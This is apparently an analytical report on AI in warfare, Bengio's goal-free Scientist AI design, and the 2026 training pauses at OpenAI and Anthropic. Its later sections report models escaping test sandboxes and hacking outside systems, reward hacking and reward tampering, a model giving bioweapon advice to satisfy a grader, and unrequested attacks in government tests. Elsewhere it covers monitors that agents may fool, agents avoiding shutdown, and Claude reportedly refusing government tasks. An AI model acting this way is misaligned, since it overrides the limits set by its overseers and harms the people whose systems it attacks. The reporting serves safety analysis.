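The winner, a small contractor called Heron Systems, used reinforcement learning for everything from the controls to the tactics, according to Janes. Its agent, Falco, trained on at least 4 billion examples, as Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports. Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights. The pilot never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Falco's best tactic was to fly at its opponent and shoot head-on, a difficult move that human pilots rarely try.

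The contest rules did not let Falco learn between fights, whereas the pilot changed his tactics and survived longer each time, according to DIGIT. Falco had learned from experience before the contest, like kind D, but it fought with frozen weights, like kind C. Five fights were too few to show whether the pilot would eventually have learned to beat Falco.

The simulator also made the problem easier by giving each agent the exact position and speed of both aircraft, so no agent had to find its enemy using radar, which can be wrong. The organisers tried to show the pilot the same information, but he saw it through a virtual-reality headset and couldn't feel the aircraft turn. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with many caveats and that pilots never trust simulation alone.

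### Real aircraft with a pilot on board

DARPA and the Air Force moved their agents from the simulator to the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research. In December 2022, agents flew it on 12 test flights against simulated opponents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Within a year they were flying against F-16s with human pilots. The program made 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place. In nose-to-nose attacks, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they would close that distance in about 1.1 seconds, too little time for a person to approve the next turn.

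Some of the work went into making the agents fly more safely. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) explains that the agents that won in simulation had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines. The agents also behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, though DARPA's programme manager says in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (I-Connect007) that this caused no major problems. The flights show that an agent can fly close to another aircraft without hitting it, but the Air Force did not announce who won the fights against human pilots, so they don't show whether an agent would beat a good pilot outside a simulator.

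A safety pilot stays on board the X-62A to take control in an emergency, according to Defence Connect. This makes the tests possible, but it also means they can't show how an agent's worst mistakes would end if nobody corrected them.

Helsing, a European defence company, trained its agent Centaur by self-play for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots rely on sensors because they can't see each other. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur gains decades of simulated experience in as little as 24 hours. In May and June 2025, Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. It manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

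Saab reports three flights of the Gripen E with Centaur, Helsing's AI agent. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two relied on a simulator and only the third was against a human pilot, in an older Gripen D. Helsing claims that Centaur already has human-level ability but gives no score. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that Saab has since flown its own agent, also trained in simulators, on the Gripen E.

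Later tests gave agents less help than the simulator had. In April 2026, an agent flying the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. In the same month, the Air Force tested safety rules that stop an agent from breaking limits its operators have set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 with a conversion kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how well such agents will perform in war and how far people can trust them.

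### What the US Air Force is buying

The Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts in June 2026, and the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In the October test that the article describes, an F-22 pilot gave one of Anduril's jets broad instructions, and software on the jet determined how to carry them out. Later that month, two of Anduril's jets performed coordinated combat manoeuvres using software from Shield AI (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*).

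Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* adds that the Air Force has asked for $996.5 million to buy more of these aircraft in 2027. The request doesn't show that the Air Force has chosen agents trained by experience, because it has not said which software it used in the F-22 test, and rules written by engineers can also turn an instruction into a manoeuvre. The F-22 pilot kept the higher-level tactical decisions.

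### Language models in intelligence and planning

Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, at first used AI to find vehicles and other objects in drone video. A predictor can do this work because labelling an object doesn't change it. The software now combines many sources of intelligence, and NATO bought a version from the American company Palantir in 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. An officer can decide what to do after asking such a model to summarise reports or compare plans.

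More is public about Anthropic's Claude, mainly because of a court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes the Washington Post as saying that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon continued to use it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

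American leaders ordered both operations, and neither article explains what Claude contributed. Support could mean anything from translating messages to ranking targets. A translation error might pass through several people before it affected an attack, while a ranking could directly influence which building a commander chose to bomb.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions on military use except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military must make operational decisions but argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous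 weapons.

The Pentagon held that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses a product it has bought. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates of the dispute with Anthropic from a court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, which it refused. In March he declared the company a supply chain risk, which stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon also ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

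Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and that Claude was no riskier than "any other 'black box' artificial intelligence model", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

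In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing permitted work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery. But Anthropic had trained the model and could supply updates, and the court also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

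Anthropic has asked for a new hearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or in its supply chain. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two limits in the petition.

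### Whether armies must use the most capable system

The dispute is evidence against the simplest form of the premise. The Pentagon decided to give up one of the strongest language models because it could not use the model as it wished, so it cares about more than capability. The evidence is weak, though, because other companies sell models that are nearly as good. The Pentagon also kept using Claude in a war after deciding to remove it, presumably because it couldn't replace the model quickly.

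The outcome is not encouraging for safety either. Anthropic lost the business because it refused to support autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and rivals without such limits could take its place. But those limits concerned how people might use Claude, not whether Claude had goals, so a predictor without goals, sold for any lawful use, would have met the Pentagon's demand.

The main argument for adopting the most capable agent is speed. If an enemy's aircraft can turn and fire without waiting for approval, a force that approves each action will lose aircraft, and under the contest model even a small disadvantage can decide a long campaign. An uncrewed jet can also take risks that no commander would ask of a pilot.

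The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Many new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

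The same directive contains much of the case for restraint. It requires realistic testing, and a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. A commander is accountable for an unlawful attack, which is fair only if the commander could foresee how the weapon would behave.

Predictability also has direct military value. Suppose a cautious agent shoots down 55 enemy aircraft for every 45 it loses. A more aggressive agent shoots down 60 for every 40 it loses, but also destroys 10 friendly aircraft by mistake. Its side then loses 50 aircraft for 60 of the enemy's, a ratio of 1.2 to 1, compared with about 1.22 to 1 for the cautious agent. The cautious agent would be the better weapon, even though the aggressive one would win more fights in a simulator without friendly aircraft.

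Pilots also have to trust the agent. A pilot who doesn't trust it will watch it constantly and gain little from handing over the controls, but too much trust may lead a pilot to miss its mistakes. I-Connect007 reports that the Air Force has measured pilots' trust in L-29 training jets, where test pilots handled larger battle tasks while an agent did the dogfighting. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Defense News that dogfighting is a good test of trust because it is so dangerous and hard to master.

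In planning, human judgment can become a formality. Suppose a language model proposes 600 possible targets in a day and two officers review them in ten-hour shifts. That leaves two minutes per target. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the army needs ten officers or must accept that the review will take longer. A faster model doesn't help unless the army also hires reviewers or lowers its standards, and in a war lowering standards is quicker.

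The record so far fits a weaker form of the premise. Six years after Falco's victory, the Air Force still keeps a pilot on board its AI-flown F-16s, and a person directed the uncrewed jet in the F-22 test. It has been willing to wait for systems that are controllable as well as capable. But it made these choices while testing, with no enemy flying better agents against it. If an enemy started winning with fully autonomous aircraft, the Air Force would face much more pressure to use them too.

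### Narrow agents trained in simulation

An air combat agent has a goal, because its developers rewarded it for destroying its opponent, but the goal is very limited. Lockheed's agent in AlphaDogfight received data on the two aircraft and controlled a throttle and three sets of control surfaces. Its reward covered a single fight of at most 300 seconds, or 15,000 actions at 50 a second. It had no information about money, computers or the people in charge of it.

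Such an agent does learn a modest form of self-preservation, since an aircraft that crashes can't score. But no fight in the simulator included a person trying to switch the agent off, so training never rewarded it for resisting. It also has no way to represent a plan for doing so. Bengio and colleagues' argument from instrumental goals applies to agents intelligent enough to work out that staying switched on would help them. A network that has learned only how two aircraft move could be superhuman at its task and still be far from able to work that out.

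An army could use narrow agents for fast fighting and predictors for planning, and might give up very little. This is a serious reply to the argument about competition, because it gives armies an alternative to both goal-free systems and general agents. It also fits Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy, since a dogfight is short, has clear rules and is easy to simulate, while planning a campaign needs broad knowledge.

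Narrow agents can still kill the wrong people. An agent that encountered only enemy aircraft in its simulator may treat an airliner as an enemy. This is an ordinary fault that engineers can test for and contain with rules like those the Air Force tried in April. The agent isn't trying to hide the fault or prevent its correction.

The tasks are also getting broader. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026), agents now fly mock dogfights routinely, and the next step is combat beyond visual range, which DARPA wants agents to handle with several aircraft at once. Such missions last longer, involve hidden enemies and may reward deception, such as sending one aircraft to draw fire away from another. Each addition makes the simulator less accurate and planning ahead more useful, though the agent would still be far from understanding its own shutdown.

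Armies could also combine narrow agents with a general one. In the October test, the F-22 pilot set the aims for the software, which chose the manoeuvres. If a language model of kind C replaced the pilot and directed hundreds of jets, each jet would still have a narrow goal, but the whole system could pursue a long campaign. Safety would then depend on the model giving the orders, however limited the agents under it were.

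Cyber operations require general skill, because finding a weakness in unfamiliar software takes broad knowledge of programming and of how people use computers. No simulator of a single task provides that knowledge, so a narrow agent cannot replace a general model in this work. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael described Anthropic's Mythos model in May as "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair software weaknesses. MeriTalk reports that the government continued to discuss using Mythos for sensitive work even while it called Anthropic a supply chain risk. An attack on a network may also leave as little time for human approval as a dogfight does.

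## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to stay competitive

A narrow agent can't do work that needs broad knowledge, and the leading general models have all been trained on outcomes. Yoshua Bengio wants to offer an alternative with broad knowledge but no goals. He and his colleagues described this system, Scientist AI, in February 2025, and his non-profit, LawZero, is developing it. Scientist AI is the most detailed proposal for a capable goal-free system.

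The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with a question-answering system that uses those theories to estimate probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expected it to help scientists with research, check the actions of AI agents, and help developers build more intelligent AI safely. Their 2026 paper on safety from honesty adds definitions and theorems. It lists what the system must do for its guarantees to hold, but leaves some engineering questions open, including how to prepare the training data.

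### What people say and what is true

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, whether or not it is true. For Scientist AI, software would first turn every source into statements that are either true or false, and label each as a communication act or a fact. A communication act records that somebody said something, with details such as the source and date. A fact is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven theorem. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true, so the model can learn from the greeting without learning to produce greetings.

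Most text would be labelled as communication acts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers could decide how to label a whole database at once, without checking each statement. The statements labelled as facts would come mainly from computer programs, formal proofs and scientific data. They would serve mainly to teach the model what a factual statement looks like, so that people could later ask it factual questions about subjects with little verified data, such as politics.

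The core model, the predictor, receives a question of the form "given *x*, is *y* true?" and outputs a probability. Training pushes this probability towards the Bayesian posterior, which results from updating initial assumptions on all the data. The initial assumptions favour theories with short descriptions. Another trained component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements in plain language that might explain the data. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system can average its answer over several sets of explanations. When the data include somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations.

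In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The training data would record only that the Society made this statement in 2025. One possible explanation is that the Earth really is flat. Another is that the Earth is round and the Society's members believe otherwise for psychological or cultural reasons. The second fits the rest of the data far better.

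An example with invented numbers shows why explanations matter. Suppose that measurements put the odds against a flat Earth at a million to one, and that a web page claiming the Earth is flat is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true. One such page lowers the odds to about 333,000 to one. If the model treated every page as independent evidence, 13 pages would make a flat Earth more likely than not, because 3¹³ is about 1.6 million. But if one shared belief explains all the pages, the other 12 add almost no evidence.

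A user could then ask separately whether a member of the Society will call the Earth flat, which has a probability close to 1, and whether the Earth is flat, which has a probability close to 0. Bengio argues that an ordinary language model can only answer the first kind of question, about what some person would say. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that current models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said they still reproduce biases that most people share.

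The design assumes that a model which learns the factual form from mathematics and science will use it correctly for politics or psychology. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this by paraphrasing or translating questions and checking whether the answers stay the same. Bengio expects that where the method fails, the model will give probabilities far from 0 and 1, indicating uncertainty. This failure is safe, but customers who keep getting answers near 50% will probably switch to a competing product.

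### Training that ignores consequences

Earlier researchers also considered building a system that only answers questions, often called an oracle. According to Bengio, they assumed that developers would have to use reinforcement learning to train it to predict well. An oracle rewarded for its future accuracy would have a goal. It could increase its reward by making the world easier to predict, or by lying to people to get more computing power.

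Scientist AI would learn to explain a fixed set of past data. Under a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, developers can't reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, or use those results to choose between saved versions of it. If the predictor's answers lead to a stock market crash, the crash can't affect that round of training. Developers may add a record of the crash to the data for a later round, as one more event to explain.

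The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers, because some forecasts change what they predict. Suppose the chance of a shop running out of bread is 0.2 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the forecast its customers read. If the forecast is 0.2, more people hurry to the shop and the chance rises to 0.3. Only a forecast of 0.4 remains correct after publication, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

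Elections are a harder case because, if enough voters follow the forecast, it could come true whichever candidate it names. The system would then in effect choose the winner. In the 2026 design, the predictor only estimates what would happen after each possible announcement. The scaffold chooses which forecast to announce, using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one likely to do less harm.

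### What the safety bound covers

With unlimited computing power, the predictor would reach the Bayesian posterior exactly. Real training stops earlier, and the imperfect predictor it produces might be dangerous by accident. The main theorem in the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability of this.

The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control, and then add a guardrail to the scaffold. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the risk of that event, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would still raise the risk by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers.

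According to the theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the share of dangerous predictors among untrained, randomly initialised ones with the same training error, measured at the error level where that share is highest. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase the share. If at most one in a trillion untrained predictors were dangerous at any error level, and training made them at most a thousand times as common, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

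Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

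They offer that figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the figure depends almost entirely on that assumption. If a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, caused all 10,000 errors, the probability of making them all would be the probability of holding that belief, which might be 1%. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a belief would conflict with the rest of the data, so training would penalise it.

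They also expect training to increase the share of dangerous predictors very little, because consequence invariance removes any signal that would favour them. Only a coincidence could then favour them, such as a link between being dangerous and being easy to train. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes such a limit and doesn't prove it. Nobody can calculate either number directly. Experiments could show that dangerous predictors are common, but not that they are rare.

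The safety argument also assumes that the guardrail would make a perfect predictor safe, but this isn't certain because small risks can add up. Suppose the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01. If the increases add up, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. The designers would therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer.

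The bound measures risk by what a perfect reasoner could anticipate from the data, so it doesn't protect against a hazard that the data don't reveal. It also covers only one predictor at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave open what happens when several interact.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

In the April 2026 interview, Bengio said that his presentations had focused too much on predictors without agency, although customers want agents. He now plans to build an agent from the predictor. For each possible action, a scaffold would use the predictor to get the probability that the action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and it would pick the action with the highest probability. Wiblin recalled that critics had once argued against the proposal on the grounds that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent.

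Suppose a traveller wants a good hotel room. The predictor gives a 92% chance of success if the agent books one room, and 97% if it books six and cancels five at the last minute. The second plan scores badly if the safety goal includes losses to hotels, but it scores higher than the first if the goal covers only the traveller's safety and money. In that case even an honest predictor would recommend the second plan, because it wasn't asked to predict the hotels' losses.

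An agent that searches through many plans will tend to find harmful ones that the guardrail misses. Suppose the search produces 100,000 harmful plans and the guardrail catches 99.99% of them. About ten will pass, and one of those may get the highest score because it takes a forbidden shortcut. To prevent this, Bengio would use the same network to propose actions and to judge their harm. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and training would keep the agent away from actions whose harm the network couldn't judge reliably.

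Such an agent would be a system of kind B, so only the predictor inside it could still be goal-free. This is a weaker form of safety than having no goals at all. Avoiding shutdown may help the agent's plans succeed, so the guardrail has to recognise and reject every plan that includes avoiding shutdown.

Bengio said in the interview that the same mathematics would give the agent the same kind of guarantee. The 2026 paper doesn't prove this and leaves the safety case for such agents to future work. It also warns that training the predictor on its own actions, with feedback on the results, would bring back the pressure towards hidden goals that the design is meant to remove. The bound therefore applies to the predictor behind its guardrail, not to the agent most customers would want.

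### Experience as data and reward as an objective

According to premise 2, agents that learn from experience are more capable. This combines the idea that a system needs data about actions and their results with the idea that its training should reward good results. Bengio accepts the first idea but rejects the second. He would train the predictor on records of what agents did, what they observed and what happened next. These records could come from any agent or person.

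Suppose a log contains 1,000 attempts to book a room. Booking through an agency worked in 60 of 100 cases, and booking directly worked in 810 of 900. Outcome training on such attempts would make a model more likely to book directly. The predictor would learn that agency bookings work 60% of the time and direct bookings 90%, without acquiring a tendency to use either method. A scaffold serving a traveller who wants a reliable booking would use these predictions to choose the direct method. If the traveller cared mainly about price, the scaffold could query the same predictor about price instead.

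Silver and Sutton's point that human data will run out is therefore a good argument for collecting experience, but not necessarily for rewarding results. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 learned partly by copying a robot trained by reward, which suggests that some of the benefit of reward can be passed on through data. But if the most useful data comes from agents trained by reward, somebody still has to build those agents.

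Records of other agents' work may also miss the situations that a new system gets itself into. Developers could add the system's own attempts to the data for a later round of training, but this takes time. Bengio acknowledges that Scientist AI would currently need retraining or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to learn from new observations. He hopes to use whatever continual learning methods other researchers develop.

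A scaffold built around the predictor may also be slower than an outcome-trained model, which can output a good action straight away because training has made good actions more likely. If the scaffold compares 50 possible actions and uses the predictor to estimate success and harm for each, it needs 100 estimates before every step. Bengio's plan to train the network to propose actions would speed this up, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

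Wiblin also raised the old worry that an oracle will be less intelligent than an agent because it can't run experiments. Bengio answered that a good predictor can estimate how much one would learn from an experiment, a quantity known as information gain. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment that would give the same result under both has a gain of 0 bits. If each theory predicts a different result with certainty, the gain is 1 bit. If each theory gives its predicted result an 80% chance, the gain is about 0.28 bits. A scaffold can use these estimates to choose the most informative experiment that passes the guardrail's safety check.

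A scaffold can choose the predictor's data without anyone rewarding the predictor for results. This answers much of Gwern Branwen's argument that agents learn better because they choose their own data. But a system that runs its own experiments is again an agent, so a laboratory would need other evidence that it was safe.

Scientist AI would face stricter rules on tool use than current agents do. Bengio and colleagues would allow it to search databases or run code if this makes its answer to the current question more accurate. They would let training reward a component for choosing tools that improve predictions, but not for completing tasks. A coding agent of kind C can learn directly from whether its program passed the tests. The predictor could study the same test results, because a program's output is a fact, but it would learn to predict which programs work, and the scaffold would then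 have to find one.

### Whether it could match current models

Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size. It would use the same kinds of neural network and the same raw data, and would benefit from other companies' improvements in areas such as memory. Only the training objective and the preparation of the data would change. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good predictor could, in principle, also do everything a text predictor does, since a user could ask it for the probability of each possible next token. They haven't tested whether current training methods would preserve this ability.

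Using the system could take more computation than you would expect from its training. If it averages over ten sets of five explanations, it has to estimate 50 hidden statements for one answer. Current reasoning models also do a lot of computation before they answer, so this may not be a disadvantage. A fair comparison would measure accuracy with the same total amount of computation.

Bengio thinks the extra reasoning could make the system more capable than current models. Today's models can write a chain of thought that sounds convincing but doesn't support the answer. Scientist AI would have to break its argument into statements, give each a probability and keep those probabilities consistent. He also expects it to handle unfamiliar situations better, because it would learn causal relationships that stay the same when circumstances change. Physical laws, for example, are the same in a new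 city as in a familiar one. These are reasons to run the experiment, but they don't yet show that Scientist AI would win.

Wiblin doubted the claim, arguing that companies would already be investing more in the approach if it made AI more capable. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand his work, and conceded that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He added that the leading companies are so intent on keeping up with one another that they focus entirely on small improvements to their current methods. A new method would require staff and code as well as money.

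Both explanations are plausible. Companies often neglect an idea that would pay off only after their next few products. But they would also show little interest if their researchers had considered the idea and doubted it would work. Publication has since removed one of Bengio's reasons, so if companies remain uninterested, that would be somewhat stronger evidence against him. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might take the risk, since it has less to lose. Bengio found this plausible but prefers a coalition of governments.

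### Changing the race

Any company that holds back alone may lose its influence, so Bengio doesn't blame the race on bad intentions. Governments similarly hesitate to regulate because they fear giving other countries an advantage.

Bengio thinks companies currently have no method that is both competitive and strongly guaranteed to be safe. If they had one, he thinks most would choose it for commercial reasons. Wiblin added that this would depend on the cost, and Bengio agreed. Banks and militaries might accept a small extra cost for safety because their mistakes can have serious consequences, and Bengio expects some of the first customers to come from these fields.

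A working system would also make regulation easier, because a government could require proof of safety without giving up the economic benefits of AI. Bengio's proposal is mainly an attempt to make premise 3 false, but it could also weaken premise 5. He also wants countries to agree on how to develop and control advanced AI, because someone could still remove the guardrail or use a safe system to seize power.

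### Obstacles and funding

LawZero's quickest route to adoption is to offer the predictor as a monitor for other companies' agents, since they could add it without replacing their systems. Wiblin estimated that building a second model of equal ability would double the computing cost, and Bengio called this roughly right. Bengio pointed out that a conventional language model of the same size would cost as much and might not be honest. He said a monitor could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. But he warned that an agent may be able to fool a monitor less intelligent than itself, so a cheaper monitor could also be less safe.

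The mathematical guarantees require training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper, but it loses the guarantees because the model has already learned to imitate people. Bengio thinks it might still make a model more honest, and LawZero plans to test both approaches. It would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune a larger model and measure whether deception falls as training continues.

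LawZero also has to show that its training doesn't make models less capable, which has already proved difficult. Its researchers found that most open models they tried scored lower on standard tests after a little fine-tuning of any kind. Bengio suspects that the developers had trained these models too closely on the tests. If so, a lower score after LawZero's training might only mean that the model had lost some of its preparation for the tests.

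When Bengio gave the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. He thought a convincing demonstration would cost hundreds of millions and a full-scale model billions. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. It will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build its own computing facility in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports contributions of C$150 million from Canada and €100 million, or over C$160 million, from Germany. These add up to slightly more than LawZero's stated maximum, so the exact total is uncertain.

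The announcement shows that two governments will pay for an alternative that companies have neglected. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect its work from market and government pressure. Large public grants may make government pressure harder to avoid, especially since ministers in both countries described the project as a way to strengthen national control over technology. The sum is also small for this industry. Even if the Canadian dollar were at par with the US dollar, C$300 million would be about 0.2% of what Anthropic had raised by the end of June.

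In April, Bengio said that a small monitor, or one made by fine-tuning, could come quickly with enough staff, but that the full agent might take "more years than months". In September, LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development. By the time LawZero has an agent to sell, its competitors will probably have replaced their products several times.

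## The training pauses of 2026

The argument about competition assumes that competition prevents companies from giving up capability for safety. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did so for a time by pausing training, mostly outcome training. After days or weeks, both resumed the same kind of training under tighter controls.

### What stopped in July and August

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four unnamed services (Fortune, 2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skill. An outside company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

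OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also suspended reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

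OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking in its safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

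Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments. An RL environment is a practice task together with the software that scores it. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The table includes OpenAI's later decisions in September:

| Company | What it paused | How long | What happened next |
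|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most RL had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
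| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

Neither company stopped all its work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 just after announcing its pause. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the company had probably finished training the model well before the announcement, and that the pause in RL was the expensive part.

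### Faulty rewards

Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies named their RL environments as a source of the problem. A badly designed reward can lead to what researchers call reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat, as happened at Cursor.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic slowed this part of its work because of what it had seen in its own training, three months before it disclosed any break-ins.

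Anthropic also tested the effects of faulty environments by training a large Claude model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the model before this training nor several models that Anthropic has released behaved as badly.

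The experiment supports Bengio's warning that rewarding outcomes can produce dangerous aims. But Anthropic chose these environments because they were flawed, and its released models, which behaved better, were also trained on outcomes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against badly designed rewards than against outcome training in general. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such incidents.

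The companies responded by trying to fix the rewards. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour partly to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

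The UK's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results. In its simulations, Astra carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute and OpenAI both tested the models without their usual protections against hacking. Better grading may have removed the behaviour OpenAI was looking for but left a similar one in place.

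### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

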